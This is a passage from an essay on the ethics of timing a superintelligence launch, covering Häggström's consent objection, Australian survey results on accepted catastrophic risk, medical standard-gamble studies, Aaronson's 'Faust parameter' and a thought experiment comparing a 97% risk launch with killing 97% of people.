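Bostrom also pointed out that his earlier papers had mostly taken the impersonal perspective, which is even further from how governments behave, and asked whether the critic would condemn those too. He thinks it is useful to work out what different moral positions imply, as philosophers normally do. The critic objected more to how the paper presents its results than to that exercise, arguing that if only the present generation matters and only AI can save it, it follows trivially that humanity should gamble on AI. That is roughly true of the now-or-never threshold but not of the timing models, in which the same moral assumption can lead to launching today or waiting for decades, depending on the death rate and the speed of safety progress.

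Not all supporters of a fast launch accept high risks, either. One supporter, who put even more weight on people alive today than Bostrom does, argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of them, but admitted that this case for speed depends "in large part on the risk being low".

### Asking for consent

Häggström raises a more basic objection, that Bostrom says nothing about getting the world's permission to launch, even though a surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, however good the odds. He calls this omission "shockingly elitist". He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

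Häggström (2025) had already made this argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, before Bostrom's paper appeared. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver does at least ask, whereas AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. The example is much better at showing why permission matters than at showing what risk is too high, because saving five minutes is a trivial reward compared with curing ageing.

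The medical standard of informed consent is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. Giving each person a veto would stop almost every large project, but without one, some people will bear consequences they never agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore proposes democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition held.

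A vote could lead to a very different decision from Bostrom's sums, even if all the voters cared only about their own lifespans. Suppose that the risk is 5% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. A planner who adds up everyone's years would launch at once, because the threshold for launching immediately is a 6% risk at the actual death rate. On American death rates, however, only men over about 53 and women over about 59 would be better off launching now than waiting a little longer. They are a minority of the world's population, so an immediate launch would lose the vote. The decisions differ because the planner considers how much each person stands to gain or lose, while a vote counts every preference equally.

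The options on the ballot would matter just as much. If the same voters had to choose between launching today and never launching, nearly all of them would choose today, since a 95% chance of living 1,400 years is better than the few decades they have left. A government could therefore win a mandate for an early launch by leaving out the option to wait.

People may also think that taking a risk with someone's life requires more justification than failing to save it. Two commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about this. One noted that cancer patients can sue a factory whose pollution made them ill, but not a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. By this reasoning, a regulator who slows AI down fails to help the sick but doesn't harm them. The other answered that a pause would block research by force, which is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head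 during an operation.

Bostrom's formula doesn't distinguish between causing a death and failing to prevent one, because it counts a year of life lost to AI the same as a year lost to disease. Someone who thinks causing a death is ten times as bad should accept a risk of at most 77% in Bostrom's main case and 4.8% in his modest one. The same limits apply to someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the same number of separate deaths.

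### What surveys have asked

Häggström is confident that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A reader of his essay replied that they would certainly accept 1% and would think seriously about 20%, and suggested a study of what others thought. Häggström conceded that his own evidence was anecdotal.

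A survey of 933 Australians included a similar trade-off with a much smaller reward. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of them wouldn't accept a 1% "catastrophic" risk in exchange for 20 more years of life and a solution to climate change. This gives Häggström some support, but half is not a majority, and people might answer differently if the reward were centuries of life. A catastrophe also needn't mean extinction. Noetel lists biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats nobody has yet considered as possible causes.

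Even so, the people who refused a 1% risk were refusing far less than the models would accept. For someone with 40 years left, 20 more years would justify a 33% risk of death if all years count equally. With a 3% discount rate and the most sharply diminishing value of extra life-years in Bostrom's range, they would still justify about 11%. Those who refused may have cared about future generations, doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or disliked gambling with everyone's lives. Their answers don't show which of these reasons they had.

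Noetel also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Whether this is consistent with a presentist model depends on how much people expect AI to lengthen their lives. If a successful launch would bring 1,400-year lives, the delay would be a mistake, because about 9% of people now alive would die during it and the risk would fall by only 4.5 percentage points. If a successful launch would add 20 years, the delay would be worthwhile, because it would raise average remaining life from 57 years to 58.

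Longer delays are harder to explain in this way. A majority would support even a 50-year delay, by which time about two-thirds of the people now alive would be dead. If AI would add 20 years to life expectancy, launching today at a 5% risk gives people an average of 57 more years, while a risk-free launch in 50 years gives them about 47. The majority may therefore care about more than the lifespans of people alive today. They may also not have thought about the deaths during the delay, since the question, as Noetel describes it, mentions only the risk that waiting would remove.

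In the same survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which has a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. People can easily demand that level of safety when the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it. Passengers can expect it of airlines because airlines have already achieved it, but nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence that safe.

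Other polls measure attitudes that are easy to mistake for accepted risk. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that 69% of Australians preferred strict rules for AI to minimal rules when those were the only two options. This shows that they want more caution, but not how many years of medical progress they would give up for it.

Surveys of how likely people think extinction is also don't measure whether they would accept the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience at a Harvard book talk for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. These people had chosen to hear a co-author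 discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they were hardly typical. Even a representative sample would have the same limitation, because someone who puts the risk at 70% could still favour a launch under Bostrom's now-or-never formula, while someone who puts it at 1% could oppose one.

### What patients' choices can show

Medical researchers measure accepted risk more directly, using a method called the standard gamble. They ask patients to imagine a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them immediately, and to name the highest risk of death they would accept. This is very similar to Bostrom's surgery comparison.

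Tsevat and colleagues asked elderly patients how much time they would give up for excellent health, and most would give up no more than one month in twelve. For someone who is neutral about risk, that is equivalent to accepting at most a one-in-12 (about 8%) chance of death for a cure. Patients who dislike risk would accept only a smaller chance.

But these patients were considering better health for a year, not centuries of extra life. They also chose the gamble freely, and if it goes badly for a patient, their children and everyone else live on. Such choices can help show how people value their own lives, but they provide little evidence about whether people would risk all of humanity. A survey testing Häggström's claim would need to ask separately about a person's own death and about extinction, offer centuries of life in good health, and let people wait for safer AI.

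### Aaronson's "Faust parameter"

Some people have said how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" in February 2023, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that someone would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as a true quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of consciousness. He wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

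This 2% is far below Bostrom's thresholds, but the two aren't comparable, because 2% is the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for knowledge. He didn't say what risk he would accept for a cure for ageing. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction at which someone would let AI development continue. He declines to give his own number, saying only that it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits.

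Some readers took Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% as his estimate of the actual danger. He pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said so. His estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction happened to be about 2% too. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing "with extreme caution". He has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about the book of that name, he wrote that he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors and that the least he could do was update his views. A higher estimate of the danger is more likely to exceed his Faust parameter, even if the parameter stays the same.

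Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Bostrom's models avoid this problem by treating the launch as a single event. If superintelligence arrives through a series of risky releases, people would have to compare the total risk with the total benefit, or each release's risk with the benefit it adds.

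### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live for centuries

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined a deal that would kill 97% of people now and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. About eight billion people would die and 250 million would survive, but average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The now-or-never formula favours this deal exactly as much as a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone, because p can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The reader thought that almost anyone would find the deal morally reprehensible.

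The reader then argued that the launch is worse than the killing, because survivors of the killing could have children and rebuild, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the killing, and since the killing is horrible, they should reject both.

The reader also tried to remove other differences between the two. A random draw could decide who dies, in case choosing the victims seems unfair, and it could select whole groups of relatives and friends, in case splitting up families seems cruel. Each change makes the killing slightly less bad, but still horrible.

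In his reply warning against calling a 97% risk "acceptable", Bostrom added that the simple model ignores how years of life are distributed and how much extra years are worth to people who already have many. He also thought there might be reasons to treat "going out and killing some random subset" of humanity differently from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were equally good or bad. A random draw gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years, and some egalitarians care about that final inequality as well as about equal chances.

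A launch does differ from the reader's deal. Everyone faces the same gamble and shares the same result, so nobody gains years through someone else's death. The reader's deal also uses some people's deaths to give the survivors long lives, whereas the deaths in a failed launch serve no purpose. Many moral traditions consider it worse to kill people as a means to an end than to expose them to a risk. That distinction matters less as the risk rises, however, and someone who launches at a 97% risk can hardly call universal death an accident.

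In both cases, each person has a 97% chance of dying within moments and a 3% chance of a very long life, and someone else has decided that they must take that gamble. If the killing is wrong mainly because the victims never agreed to it, the launch is wrong for the same reason.

The argument that a launch is worse than the killing depends on concern for future generations, which a strict presentist lacks. A planner with that view can call the two equally good without contradiction, but must then either accept the killing or find a reason against it that the formula leaves out. Concern for equality makes the launch look better than the killing, since it leaves everyone alive or everyone dead, while concern for humanity's future makes it look worse. Someone with both concerns could rank the two either way and still reject both.

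The reader pointed out that the same comparison applies to Bostrom's later models, at whatever risk remains at the recommended launch time. Even accepting a 6% risk, the threshold at the actual death rate, is equivalent in the formula to accepting the certain death of about 500 million people in exchange for very long lives for everyone else.
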